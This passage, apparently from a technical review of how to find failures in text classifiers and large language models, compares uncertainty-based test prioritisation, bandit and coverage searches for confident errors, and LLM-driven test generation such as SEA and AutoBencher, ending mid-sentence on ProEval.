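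The four simple scores tie exactly because there are only two classes. They place the average failure about 26% of the way down the list, compared with halfway down in random order. The best possible APFD is one minus half the error rate, because even a perfect ranking has to list the failures one after another. These models misclassified about 16% of reviews, so the maximum is about 92%. The simple scores therefore achieve a little over half of the possible improvement over random order, and slightly less than half once the corrupted reviews are added.

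The worst neuron coverage ranking had an APFD of 26.5%. Reversing it would have raised this to 73.5%, as good as the uncertainty scores, but a tester without labels could not know to reverse it. On the image tasks, the same method was much closer to random.

The results on images were broadly similar. The simple scores reached about 98% on the original digits and 71% on the colour photographs, and Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between DeepGini and least confidence on any of the image data. DeepGini outperformed neuron coverage and surprise by a large and statistically significant margin. It ranked a set of digits in under two seconds, while distance-based surprise took more than 17 minutes.

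They did find a flaw in the original experiments, which had used adversarial examples as the harder inputs. An adversarial example is an input altered just enough to change the model's answer. The model therefore gives the wrong class only slightly more probability than the next most likely class, so any score based on the output probabilities easily picks out the input. DeepGini's APFD on the harder digits was above 98% in the original study but about 88% with realistic corruptions.

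### Other language tasks

Sentiment classification is a convenient case because each text gets one label and one set of probabilities. In *Multimodal Surprise Adequacy Analysis of Inputs for Natural Language Processing DNN Models*, Kim and Yoo (2021) compared surprise and uncertainty scores on three kinds of language task. They plotted the model's accuracy as they added inputs from least to most surprising, and then in the opposite order, instead of using APFD. If a score is useful, the two curves should start far apart.

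Surprise and entropy both worked when the task was to classify news articles by topic or film reviews by sentiment. Two scores based on dropout sampling barely separated easy texts from hard ones, which fits the weak dropout result on film reviews in the replication. Ties may be part of the reason, since every input on which all the runs agree gets a variation ratio of zero. The dropout scores did better than the other two on a five-way sentiment task where the model was right only 45% of the time. Kim and Yoo suspected that such a poorly trained model can't be used to judge reliably what is normal.

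The second task was entity recognition, in which a model tags the names of people, places and organisations in a sentence. The likelihood-based and Mahalanobis versions of surprise sometimes failed to separate right tags from wrong ones, and in some cases ranked them backwards. The activations for a single tag formed several clusters, so an ordinary name could lie far from the overall average. Measuring the distance to the nearest cluster helped in many cases. A score that averaged the log-probability over a whole sentence was also unreliable, perhaps because it gave every word the same value.

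Question answering was the hardest task. The models had to pick out the passage in a Wikipedia paragraph that answered a question, and surprise only weakly indicated which answers were wrong. One model was right more often on questions with high likelihood-based surprise than on those with low surprise. A score that ranks inputs well on one task can therefore be useless or misleading on another, and a tester without labels won't be able to tell when this happens.

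### Very small budgets

A tester can't work out from an APFD of 73.5% how many failures to expect from the first 20 labels. Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) studied budgets of that size in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*. They had in mind people whose software learns from them. For example, only the owner of a mailbox can judge whether an automatic filing system files messages correctly, and the owner won't check many.

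They trained two older types of text classifier on newsgroup posts, news stories and office emails, then selected 5 to 25 tests by several methods. Ranking by least confidence, which puts the texts the classifier is least sure about first, found the most failures in five of the six combinations of classifier and dataset. The most accurate classifier was wrong on 3.5% of news stories but failed 63% of the tests chosen by least confidence, about 18 times the rate expected from random selection. Ranking texts by their average distance from the training data usually found the second most failures.

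Groce and colleagues also simulated how people might choose texts without help. One method picked the most typical example of each category, and another picked texts with the most informative words. Neither usually did better than random choice, and sometimes they did significantly worse, because even a poor classifier gets typical texts right. These methods are the closest the experiments come to a fixed test suite, and their results suggest that a suite of textbook examples would find few failures. They are not a fair test of CheckList, because its templates target known weak spots such as negation.

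To check whether the selected failures were near-copies of one another, they kept only the highest-ranked test from each set of similar texts. At worst, this lowered the share of failures moderately. Text similarity is only a proxy for a shared cause of failure, but they found some support for using it. When they added a failing text to the training data with its correct label, similar texts were about twice as likely as random ones to change from a wrong label to a right one.

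They then gave the methods to 48 people, none of them computer science students. Each person had ten minutes per method to find mistakes among 200 newsgroup messages, about 30 of which the classifier had mislabelled. Participants found an average of 12.2 failures with the least-confidence ranking, compared with 6.5 when they searched without guidance. Ranking by distance from the training data gave 10.3, and putting messages that lacked informative words first gave 10.0. The guided versions also marked similar messages automatically after each judgement, so the improvement can't be attributed to the ranking alone.

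The average does not show how much the methods differed on one failure. The classifier labelled a short message asking about the Mission Aviation Fellowship as computers instead of religion, with high confidence. Among people who had this message, 9 of 24 found the mistake using the least-confidence method, compared with 19 of 23 using the method that looked for missing words.

### Confident errors

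Ranking by uncertainty puts confident errors, such as a wrong answer given with a probability of 0.99, at or near the bottom of the list. If a defect makes a model confidently wrong, as misreading negated praise might, all the failures it causes can end up there.

Correcting the model's probabilities does not necessarily improve the ranking. Suppose a two-class model is wrong 10% of the time when its confidence is 0.99 and 50% of the time when its confidence is 0.60. It is overconfident at both levels, but the ranking is still right because the less confident answers are wrong more often. Scaling down all its probabilities by the same rule would make them more accurate without changing the order. The ranking suffers when the model has high confidence on particular groups of inputs but often fails on them, and a general correction does not change where those groups rank.

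Groce and colleagues counted only "surprise failures", those on which the classifier's confidence exceeded a threshold. As the threshold rose past 0.5, ranking by least confidence stopped finding any. Ranking by distance from the training data still beat random choice significantly at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 in three of the six combinations. It did poorly on newsgroup posts with one classifier, probably because the failures there came from overlapping topics rather than unusual texts. A tester who cares about confident errors may therefore prefer a score that finds fewer failures overall. Groce and colleagues suggested combining several scores but did not test this.

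Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *FAST*, tried to repair the uncertainty scores themselves. They suspected that some internal features, meaning the outputs of neurons in a late layer, contribute little to correct answers but can push up the confidence of wrong ones. Their method has four steps:

1. For each class, collect training examples that the model classifies correctly with a confidence above 0.9.
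2. Switch off one feature at a time and record how much the average confidence falls.
3. Mark the features that matter least, typically 3% to 10% of them, as noise for that class.
4. Run each test input with the noisy features for its predicted class switched off, and compute DeepGini or another score from the new probabilities.

If the theory is right, confident errors should lose more confidence than correct answers and so move up the list. On eight image models, the average APFD rose from 83.0% with plain DeepGini to 85.4%. The gain was larger at small budgets, where the method found about 14% more errors than the usual uncertainty scores did.

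On film reviews, the APFD rose only from 69.7% to 70.5%. In a list of 1,000 reviews, that would move the average failure up by about eight places. A competing method, which averages each input's probabilities with those of its nearest neighbours, made almost no difference there. Chen and colleagues suggested that features in text are more entangled than those in images. With either method, most confident errors on text probably stay near the bottom of the list. FAST also requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial model don't have.

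Hu, Guo and colleagues objected in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) that researchers had tried promising selection methods only in simple scenarios. Their later study, *Assessing the robustness of test selection methods for deep neural networks* (2025), found that choosing an unsuitable layer can make selection worse than random.

### Language models fine-tuned on code

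Results on newer models are similar but less consistent. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) tested 17 language models that others had fine-tuned to classify computer code. The three tasks were to spot pairs of code fragments that do the same thing, find security vulnerabilities, and identify technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make code hard to maintain. They set a budget of 200 labels and repeated each selection 30 times.

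Most of the methods drew inputs at random with a probability that rose with the score, rather than simply taking the top 200. This also lets a tester estimate accuracy from the same sample. On the code-pair task, purely random choice found about 41 failures, while the best method found about 92 when guided by margin and 97 when guided by distance-based surprise. The surprise result was much less dependable, with the middle half of its results spanning 78 failures, compared with 8 for margin.

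On vulnerabilities, the uncertainty scores led to about 95 failures, compared with about 77 for random choice, as estimated from the models' reported accuracies. Because these models were wrong on more than a third of the inputs, even a perfect method could have found only 2.6 times as many failures as random choice, or 200. On technical debt, the uncertainty scores led to about 102 failures, compared with about 80 for random choice, but distance-based surprise did better than both.

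One method that Asgari and colleagues tried uses earlier test results to choose later tests. It groups the inputs by score and gives more tests to groups with a high observed failure rate, plus a bonus for groups it has tested little. With distance-based surprise as the score, it found 126 failures on technical debt, the most on that task, compared with 119 for the best method that did not use the results. But it fell well short on the other two tasks, finding at most 62 failures on code pairs and 82 on vulnerabilities. The method is a weak test of how much using results can help, because it can learn only which scores go with failures, not whether the failures share a topic or wording.

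### Large language models that write their answers

A model that writes free text has no single probability for its answer, so Asgari and colleagues left out free-text tasks. The three main substitutes are combining the probabilities of the individual tokens (words or word fragments), asking the model to state its confidence, and running it several times to see whether the answers agree.

Agreement is hard to measure because two answers can differ in wording and mean the same thing. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* uses semantic entropy, which handles this by grouping the sampled answers by meaning and then applying the entropy formula to the share of answers in each group. With ten answers, the score is 0 if all of them agree and 0.90 if six mean one thing, three another and one a third.

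Researchers disagree about which signal is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, while Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better for less common questions. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found agreement between samples better than stated confidence. The paper adds that the best signal can change with how researchers measure it, even when the answers are the same. Testers also need more than calibration, because a well-calibrated model can still give nearly every answer the same confidence, which provides no useful ranking.

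A model's token probabilities and its reported confidence may also overlap as signals of uncertainty. In models that write out their reasoning, *Oops, Wait* (2026) compared the probabilities of tokens associated with correct and incorrect reasoning. The gap between the two correlated strongly with the confidence that the models reported. If this holds more widely, asking a model how sure it is would often add little to its token probabilities, and both signals could miss a confident error.

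Indirect evidence suggests that disagreement between samples marks harder questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that gives more attempts to questions on which a model's first answers disagree. Across five open models and five reasoning tasks, this method had better average accuracy than giving every question the same number of attempts. The gains were largest when the budget allowed only about four to eight attempts per question. Because the result concerns answering questions, it does not show how many failures a tester would find per label.

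Comparing two models is another option. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a small model solved mathematics problems while a larger reasoning model assigned probabilities to each token of the solution. The two disagreed sharply at only a few points, mostly early on, and the amount of disagreement helped predict which solutions would end in a wrong answer. This method requires a stronger model, which someone testing the best available model doesn't have.

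Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Ten answers for each of the parcel company's 50,000 messages would require 500,000 runs before anyone labelled a message. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if it gave the same right answer ten times. To find such errors, a tester needs information beyond the model's own confidence, such as the failures already found.

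## Experiments that learn where failures cluster

Once a tester has found one confident error, a loop can use that error to search for similar ones. Researchers have tried this on existing pools and corpora since about 2016. Their methods differ in how they judge similarity between inputs, and in whether later examples of the same problem count as much as the first.

### Searching for confident errors

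In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) proposed an early algorithm for finding confident errors, which they call unknown unknowns. In their example, a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats may learn to tell the animals apart by colour, and will then confidently label every white dog a cat.

Their algorithm searches the inputs to which the target model assigns one chosen class with a confidence above 0.65. It divides them into parts whose members have similar features and similar confidence, and describes each part with a short rule, such as the presence or absence of certain words. It then treats the parts as a bandit problem, in which each part is like a slot machine with an unknown payout. After testing one input from every part, the loop always goes to the part with the highest value of

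average payoff + √(2 ln N / N<sub>i</sub>),

where N is the number of tests so far and N<sub>i</sub> is the number in part i. The payoff is 1 for a failure, minus a small charge for longer texts. Suppose the loop has run 40 tests. Ignoring the charge, a part with five failures in ten tests scores 0.50 + 0.86 = 1.36, while a part with no failures in three tests scores 0 + 1.57. The loop therefore goes to the less explored part, even though it has found nothing there yet.

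Because the loop never tests an input twice, it can use up the failures in a part. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore give older results less weight as a part shrinks. If 40 inputs remained in a part when the loop recorded a result and 20 remain now, that result gets half its original weight.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tried the method on 10,000 film-review sentences sorted by sentiment, 10,000 sentences sorted as subjective or objective, 50,000 Amazon reviews, and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. The budget was 20% of the search space. The failures clustered in certain parts. Their entropy, which here measures how evenly they are spread, was 32% to 37% lower than when parts of the same size were filled at random. The researchers report that the full method came closer to the best possible payoff on all four datasets than random choice, ranking by least confidence, or two rankings by distance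 from the training data.

These results come from simple classifiers that are now outdated, and the experiment on film sentences favoured the method. To create confident errors, the researchers deleted whole subgroups of negative sentences from the training data, which almost guarantees that the errors will share features. The Amazon reviews are a more natural test, because the model was trained on reviews of electronics and then classified reviews of books. The method still outperformed the alternatives there, although a standard bandit rule did slightly better when it used the same parts.

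The threshold of 0.65 is also low. A model whose confidence is accurate should be wrong about 35% of the time at that level, so a single error isn't very surprising. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) instead looks for places where a model is wrong more often than its confidence implies.

### Rewarding coverage instead of numbers

*A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) showed that a loop that rewards every failure equally can return the same kind of failure repeatedly. On the animal pictures, the first failures that the bandit method returned were nearly identical tabby cats, most of them near a cage.

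They replaced the count of failures with a measure of coverage. Each failure covers the inputs around it, to a degree that falls with distance, and the value of a set of failures is

U = Σ<sub>x</sub> c(x) × max<sub>q</sub> sim(x, q).

The sum runs over every input x in the search space, c(x) is the target model's confidence on x, and the maximum picks out the known failure q most similar to x. Suppose the parcel company has four messages with negated praise and two sarcastic ones. Each message has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.9 to others of its kind and 0 to the other kind, and the confidence is close enough to 1 to ignore. The first failure on negated praise adds 1 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.7 to the sum. A second one adds only 0.1, because the sum already counted that message at 0.9. A failure on a sarcastic message would add 1.9.

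Whether an input will fail is unknown until it is tested, so the loop multiplies each possible gain by an estimated chance of failure. It bases the first estimate on the model's confidence, then adjusts it according to how often inputs in the same cluster have failed. If another negated message has an 80% chance of failing and a sarcastic one has a 10% chance, the expected gains are 0.08 and 0.19, so the loop tests the sarcastic message.

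Bansal and Weld rebuilt the same four datasets. On average, their method achieved 24% more coverage than the bandit on the subjectivity sentences, 43% more on the sentiment sentences and 42% more on the Amazon reviews. On those datasets, it reached 59% to 74% of the coverage of a greedy search that was given every failure in advance. The bandit did worse than ranking inputs by least confidence, which is not surprising because Lakkaraju and colleagues had not designed it to maximise coverage.

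The comparison did not include random choice, which can be hard to beat when the aim is variety. Coverage also depends on the words that two texts share, so a set of failures with high coverage contains texts that look different but may not have different causes.

In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law ask crowd workers to write new inputs, so the search isn't limited to an existing pool. They summarise the model's confident predictions as a set of decision rules and challenge the workers to write inputs that contradict those rules.

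### Using other models to expose confident errors

A confident error may still be detectable if another model gives a different answer. Pascual, Bercher and colleagues (2023), in *An Active Learning Pipeline for NLU Error Detection in Conversational Agents*, used this idea to check a classifier that identifies what users of a digital assistant want. They flagged any request on which the classifier and two larger models did not all agree, then grouped the flagged requests by topic for a person to review. In each round, they retrained all three models on the new labels, so earlier failures influenced which requests they flagged next.

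In one group, the classifier mistook questions about the user's calendar, such as "When is my next dentist appointment", for requests to delete an event. Another group looks more like a labeling problem. The classifier read "How much is a flight from Washington to Montreal" as a question about airfare, which seems right, but the stored label was "flight".

On the company's own data, the classifier needed 36% of the training labels to perform as well as it did with all of them. Pascual and colleagues did not report its performance with a random 36%, so the result doesn't show that the selection method helped. The result also measures how useful the labels were for training rather than how many failures they revealed.

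### Confirming a pattern of failures

In *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2023) search for failure patterns directly. They link two inputs if each is among the other's nearest neighbours, then remove every input that the model classifies correctly. Each remaining connected group of at least M failures is a failure pattern. The tester chooses M, and a higher value requires more evidence for a pattern.

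Their loop uses a Gaussian process to estimate the chance that each input belongs to an unconfirmed pattern, based on the results for inputs with similar features and similar predicted labels. Once M connected failures confirm a pattern, the method treats those failures as passes, which lowers the estimates nearby and moves the search elsewhere.

Choosing a batch by these estimates alone could fill it with near-copies. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore use a determinantal point process, a statistical model that favours varied sets. It scores a batch by the determinant of a matrix

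L = θS + (1 − θ)P,

where S contains the similarities between inputs and P has their estimated chances of failure on its diagonal. For a batch of two inputs, i and j, the determinant is L<sub>ii</sub>L<sub>jj</sub> − L<sub>ij</sub>², so a high similarity between them lowers the score.

Suppose messages A and B each have a 0.8 chance of failure and a similarity of 0.9, while C has a 0.5 chance of failure and resembles neither. With θ = 0, A and B score 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while A and C score 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. With θ = 0.5, A and B score 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.45² = 0.61, while A and C score 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.68. The loop therefore picks the more varied pair when θ = 0.5.

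Nguyen and Nguyen tested the method on 15 image datasets, with 25 labels per round. The table gives the averages. BADGE and Coreset are active learning methods designed for choosing training data.

| Method | Share of data labelled before the first pattern | Patterns found after labelling 10% | Patterns found after labelling 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 (likely failures only) | 11% | 24% | 33% |
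| θ = 0.25 | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| θ = 0.5 | 16% | 17% | 31% |
| θ = 0.75 | 17% | 14% | 24% |
| θ = 1 (variety only) | 36% | 0% | 7% |
| Random choice | 33% | 1% | 6% |
| BADGE | 40% | 0% | 2% |
| Coreset | 44% | 0% | 2% |

Selecting for variety alone did no better than random choice, similar to the weak results for adaptive random testing on ordinary software. The gain came from using past failures. A little variety did help on the datasets with the most isolated failures, where the loop found its first pattern after labelling 16% of the data with θ = 0.25, compared with 22% with no weight on variety (θ = 0). Nguyen and Nguyen explain that without variety, the loop can spend a long time labelling data around isolated failures that aren't part of a pattern.

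The gap between the loop and random choice partly results from how a pattern is defined. A random tester may find one member of a pattern early, but the pattern doesn't count as found until the tester has found M connected members. The patterns are also groups of neighbours in the same feature space that the loop searches, so the failures it looks for are certain to cluster there. Defects in a language model may cluster less neatly.

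### Stochastic error ascent

For large language models, the most direct evidence comes from *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, which calls its method stochastic error ascent, or SEA. The corpus is the English Wikipedia, divided into 28.8 million paragraphs from 7.1 million pages. The search works as follows:

1. The loop draws 40 paragraphs from across 13 broad categories.
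2. GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions about each paragraph, including rewordings of the same question. The target model answers them without seeing the paragraph.
3. If the target model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the paragraph becomes a source and leaves the corpus.
4. For every source, the loop retrieves the 50 most similar items. To save time, it first compares the source with the summaries of whole pages, then with the paragraphs of the pages that match.
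5. It picks 40 of the retrieved paragraphs at random as the next batch.
6. It keeps a record of which sources led to which later paragraphs. If the average error on the paragraphs that descend from a source is below 50%, the loop stops using that source.

For example, if a source's descendants have error rates of 60%, 40% and 20%, their average is 40% and the loop drops the source. A full run has 20 steps, for a total of 20 × 40 × 25 = 20,000 questions.

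The researchers ran SEA on eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The overall error rate rose steeply in the first few steps and then levelled off.

To test whether the error rate rose only because the questions were hard, the researchers repeated the search on four of the models with parts of the method switched off. When the loop chose every batch at random, the overall error rate barely rose. When it used past failures but never dropped a source, the error rate was in between, falling behind the full method after a few steps. Every version used the same corpus and wrote questions the same way, so the difference can be attributed to how the loop chose paragraphs. This is good evidence that past failures can guide a search through text in tests of models that nobody had deliberately damaged.

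It is stronger evidence about failures than about defects, though. In one example, GPT-4o gave 1998 instead of 2000 as the year James B. Stump received his doctorate. In others, it named the wrong venue for an art exhibition. A model can lack thousands of such facts without any shared cause that a developer could repair, apart from thin coverage of obscure subjects. The researchers had a language model summarise the errors, but its descriptions, such as trouble with chronology and location details, were too broad to guide a repair.

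Some of the failures may not be real. The researchers took 1,000 questions that GPT-4o had missed and asked them again with the source text in the prompt. It answered 28.6% correctly, when guessing among four options would score 25%. They concluded that the model trusted its memory over the text. Wrong answer keys or unclear questions could produce the same result. Human checkers passed all 1,000 questions in a random sample, but that sample wasn't limited to questions the model had missed.

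### SEA's headline comparisons

*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* reports that SEA found 26.7% more errors than AutoBencher, which builds a benchmark around a given topic, and 40.7 times as many as Automated Capability Discovery, in which a language model invents the test tasks.

The smaller figure is more trustworthy because it compares error rates on equal numbers of questions, about 2,000 for each method. SEA's average error rate was 0.38 and AutoBencher's was 0.30, or about 760 failures against 600. The largest gap was on DeepSeek-V3, at 0.42 against 0.26. But AutoBencher also searches for difficult material, so the result does not show how much a loop improves on a fixed suite. SEA's 2,000 questions also cover only about 80 paragraphs, at 25 questions per paragraph, so many of its failures are probably repeats of the same missing fact.

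The 40.7-fold figure compares the number of failed tasks found by Automated Capability Discovery with the number of paragraphs SEA found on which the model got more than half the questions wrong. There is no obvious way to convert one count into the other, and the claim that SEA costs 599 times less per error has the same problem. The researchers also attribute SEA's advantage mainly to an outside knowledge base, which a random search could use too.

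Writing the 20,000 questions cost between $28 and $33 for each target model. Answering them cost from $0.35 for GPT-4o-mini to $48 for DeepSeek-R1, which wrote 19.6 million tokens of output, mostly reasoning. A random search would need the same number of questions and answers. Choosing questions by past failures therefore adds very little to the price of a test, apart from preparing the Wikipedia index once, and even a small increase in the failure rate would justify it.

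### Searching by topic

*Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) applied the bandit approach to about 3,000 web topics to find English texts that are hard to translate. A text's difficulty was 100 minus the quality score Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its translation, averaged over three translation systems and four target languages.

With a fixed probability, their best method tries a topic it has never sampled. Otherwise, it takes another text from the topic with the highest average difficulty so far, up to a limit per topic. A greedy version without the limit got stuck on a single topic. After 4,500 texts, or 6% of the 75,000 needed to sample every topic fully, the ten topics the best method chose were almost as hard as the actual ten hardest.

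For $104, the method found ten topics with an average difficulty of 19.7, compared with 16.3 for random sampling. Xu and colleagues estimate from simulated topics that random sampling would reach only 18.2 even for $10,403. Random sampling does badly here partly because it draws only a few texts per topic, so the topics that look hardest are often ones that happened to produce a single difficult text. Identifying the hardest topics requires testing the same topic repeatedly, so a hundredfold saving on this task doesn't imply a hundredfold saving in finding failures.

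They also compared their topics with existing fixed translation benchmarks. The five hardest topics scored between 21.0 and 39.5, while the hardest section of any benchmark scored 17.3, even though its texts were much longer. The comparison somewhat favors the search, because it sets the five worst of 3,000 narrow topics against averages over broad sections such as news or speech. Some equally narrow topics within the benchmarks might be just as hard.

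Because a Gemini model did the scoring, the search could have found texts that were hard only by Gemini's scores. The chosen texts also got harder by an independent quality measure, which went from 8.0 to 12.7 over the first 6,000 steps.

### How well similarity predicts failure

Xu and colleagues tried to improve their search by using information from each topic's neighbours, so that the loop could skip a topic if all its neighbours were easy. This did not improve the search, which they took as a sign of "limited local difficulty correlation". Hard texts clustered within topics, but a topic's difficulty did little to predict the difficulty of neighbouring topics.

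This seems to conflict with the success of SEA, which moves from one paragraph to similar ones. The reason may be that the two methods measure similarity differently. SEA compares embeddings, while Xu and colleagues counted the keywords two topics shared. Their five hardest topics, which included leasehold estates, removal jurisdiction and victim impact statements, were all about law. A measure based on meaning might have shown that they were related.

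Even with embeddings, a paragraph's text only loosely predicts whether a model will fail on it. The SEA researchers tried to replace part of their search with BERT, an older and much smaller language model. They trained it on 4,402 paragraphs from 50 rounds of searching for GPT-4o's errors, to predict whether GPT-4o would answer at least half of a paragraph's questions correctly. Two sizes of BERT were right on 66% and 68% of held-out paragraphs. Always guessing the more common outcome would score at least 50%, so the gain is modest.

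The test was hard because the search had already selected every paragraph for its resemblance to a past failure, so the predictor had to tell difficult paragraphs from similar ones rather than from random text. Still, it wasn't good enough to let the researchers scan all 28.8 million paragraphs without running the target model.

### Failures that carry over to other models

If failures found on one model also occur on others, a tester can reuse the results of an expensive search as a fixed test suite. The SEA paper checked this by giving each model the questions that the search had collected for the others. It excluded DeepSeek-R1 because of the cost.

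The correlation between GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's results was 0.917 on the questions collected for GPT-4o, but only 0.423 on those collected for GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which come from different developers, it was between 0.4 and 0.5. The questions collected for the two GPT models were fairly easy for other models, while those collected for DeepSeek-V3 were hard for nearly all of them. A saved set of questions can therefore be a useful test of another model, but it will miss many of that model's own weaknesses.

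Hard topics seem to carry over from one system to another better than individual hard questions do. In the translation experiment, the ten hardest topics for one system had an average rank between 10th and 48th for another, out of about 3,000. Changing the target language made more difference than changing the system, with an average rank as low as 345th between German and Chinese.

In 2026, Huang and colleagues used ProbeLLM to map the failures of successive GPT and Mistral models. Some weaknesses persisted from one version to the next, but overall the failures shrank into fewer, tighter clusters. These were often in narrow subjects, such as the hyperfine splitting of atomic energy levels. A loop that starts from random tests could easily miss them.

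## Experiments in which a language model writes the next test

If the parcel company starts offering lockers next month, none of its 50,000 old messages will mention them, so searching that pool can't find the classifier's mistakes about lockers. A loop that writes its own tests can produce a message about a locker straight away. It can also vary a known failure in ways that no customer tried.

If a generated message is invalid or its expected answer is wrong, the loop may record a failure when the mistake was in the test.

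### Grammars for text classifiers

Before language models could write usable tests, researchers generated tests from grammars, which are rules for which words and phrases can fill each position in a sentence. *Grammar Based Directed Testing of Machine Learning Systems* (Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2019) describes Ogma, a tool that searches for new failures close to those it has already found.

Ogma looks for errors without an answer key by comparing two classifiers that do the same job. It sends each sentence to both and calculates the Jaccard index of the categories they return, which is the number of categories in both sets divided by the number in either. If one classifier returns "pets" and "family" and the other returns "pets", "sports" and "science", the index is 1/4. Ogma counts an error when the index is below a threshold the tester chooses.

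In the paper's example, the two classifiers disagree about "Mary saw my dog". Ogma changes "Mary" to "Bob" and the disagreement disappears, so it goes back to the original sentence and changes "dog" to "cat". The classifiers still disagree, so the next change starts from "Mary saw my cat". The method therefore relies on the clustering assumption.

On three commercial text classifiers, up to 90% of the sentences that Ogma generated caused errors. Ogma was up to 489% more effective than drawing random sentences from the same grammar. Both figures are best cases, and sentences that differ by one word probably often fail for the same reason, so Ogma's advantage in finding distinct defects may be much smaller. Because Ogma compares two classifiers, it also misses any mistake that both make.

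In *ASTRAEA*, Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay used grammars to test for unfair treatment. Their tool generates pairs of sentences that differ only in a detail such as occupation, gender or religion, and counts a failure if the output changes, so it needs no labels, like CheckList's invariance tests. For example, Google's sentiment service gave "The CEO feels enraged" a score of −0.7 and "The cleaner feels enraged" a score of 0.6.

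Astraea starts with random sentences, identifies which words are most responsible for the failures, and then uses those words more often. This second phase raised the failure rate by a factor of 1.6. Across 18 systems, the tool ran about 573,000 tests and found about 102,000 failures.

Soremekun and colleagues also compared Astraea with CheckList, a tool for writing fixed test suites. Few experiments compare a loop with such a tool. Astraea was only 1.03 times as effective as CheckList at revealing fairness errors. One likely reason is that someone testing for bias already knows which words to vary, so there is little left for a loop to find.

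Researchers still use grammars. *GenFair* (2025) tests large language models for fairness, and its evaluation includes 7,000 sentences generated in Astraea's style. *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation* (2025) describes a loop that uses test results to learn how often to apply each grammar rule, although it tests ordinary programs rather than language models. But a grammar can produce only what its author allowed for. The one in *GenFair* has five verbs and six adjectives, so every sentence ends in one of 30 ways, such as "feels happy" or "seems angry".

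### Proposing topics from earlier results

A language model can propose topics that nobody listed in advance. In AutoBencher, Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to propose five topics in each of eight rounds and write 50 questions on each topic, for up to 2,000 questions in total. The next prompt lists every earlier topic with the target model's accuracy on it, and includes an instruction to propose topics on which accuracy will be low. For example, the list might show 90% for important events in the Second World War and 70% for the history of science. A run costs about $15.

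The generator also receives material that the target model doesn't, such as a Wikipedia article or the result of running Python code, so it can write questions that it could not have answered unaided. Factual topics must have a Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 views, to avoid trivia.

Li and colleagues tested how much the earlier results helped by leaving them out of the prompt and asking only for important, difficult and varied topics. The table gives the error rate of the most accurate model on the final set of questions.

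| Subject | Human-written benchmarks | AutoBencher without earlier results | AutoBencher with earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 10.3% | 25.7% | 44.0% |
| Economics | 5.6% | 20.6% | 32.1% |
| Science | 40% | 14.4% | 47.5% |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison, because both versions used the same generator and reference material. Using earlier results multiplied the error rate by about 1.6 in economics, 1.7 in history and 3.3 in science. Li and colleagues explain that GPT-4 tends to propose well-known topics, which are easy, unless it has information about which topics are hard for the target model.

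These are error rates on one chosen topic per subject, so they do not show what share of all 2,000 tests failed. AutoBencher chooses that topic by adding up

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability.

Difficulty is the best model's error rate. Separability is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean, and novelty is higher when existing benchmarks would not predict the models' ranking. For history, difficulty is 0.39, separability is 0.44 and novelty is 0.42, so the best model's failures account for only about a third of the score.

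The comparison with human-written benchmarks is weaker, because it compares a topic selected partly for its difficulty with broad subjects such as high school world history. Li and colleagues say that their improvements hold in every domain, but in their own results for multilingual questions, the best model's error rate was 60.6% on the human-written benchmark and only 11.3% on AutoBencher's questions.

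The search found weaknesses that broader tests had not revealed. Gemini Pro ranked about 6th on existing economics benchmarks but 16th on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. OpenChat-3.5, a much smaller model, rose from about 8th to 2nd.

### Looking for new kinds of task

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, use earlier tests mainly to avoid repetition. Their loop keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. Each round has four steps:

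1. The generator reads a random sample of the archive and proposes a new kind of task. It writes the task as a Python program, with instructions for the target model and a way to score the answer.
2. It checks how easily the target model solves the task and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The target model attempts the task several times. The loop records a capability if the model consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

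Lu and colleagues ran their loop for 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o as both generator and target model, and it produced 1,330 new tasks at about $0.10 each. About 20% of the proposals were still new at the end. GPT-4o failed some surprisingly simple tasks. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat", it did the first two but left "Dog" in place.

People judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, although it was slightly too generous, so it probably missed some failures. Lu and colleagues did not compare the loop with random generation or a fixed suite, so their results show that a loop can keep inventing tasks, but not that it finds more failures for the same effort. The archive rewards new tasks whether or not the target model fails on them, so a search for failures would need a different objective.

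### How ProEval uses other models' failures

ProEval addresses that objective directly, with a surrogate that Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind train on other models' results.

This is simplest when the earlier models answered the same questions. The surrogate's starting prediction for each question is the share of those models that got it wrong. Its covariance for two questions, j and k, is

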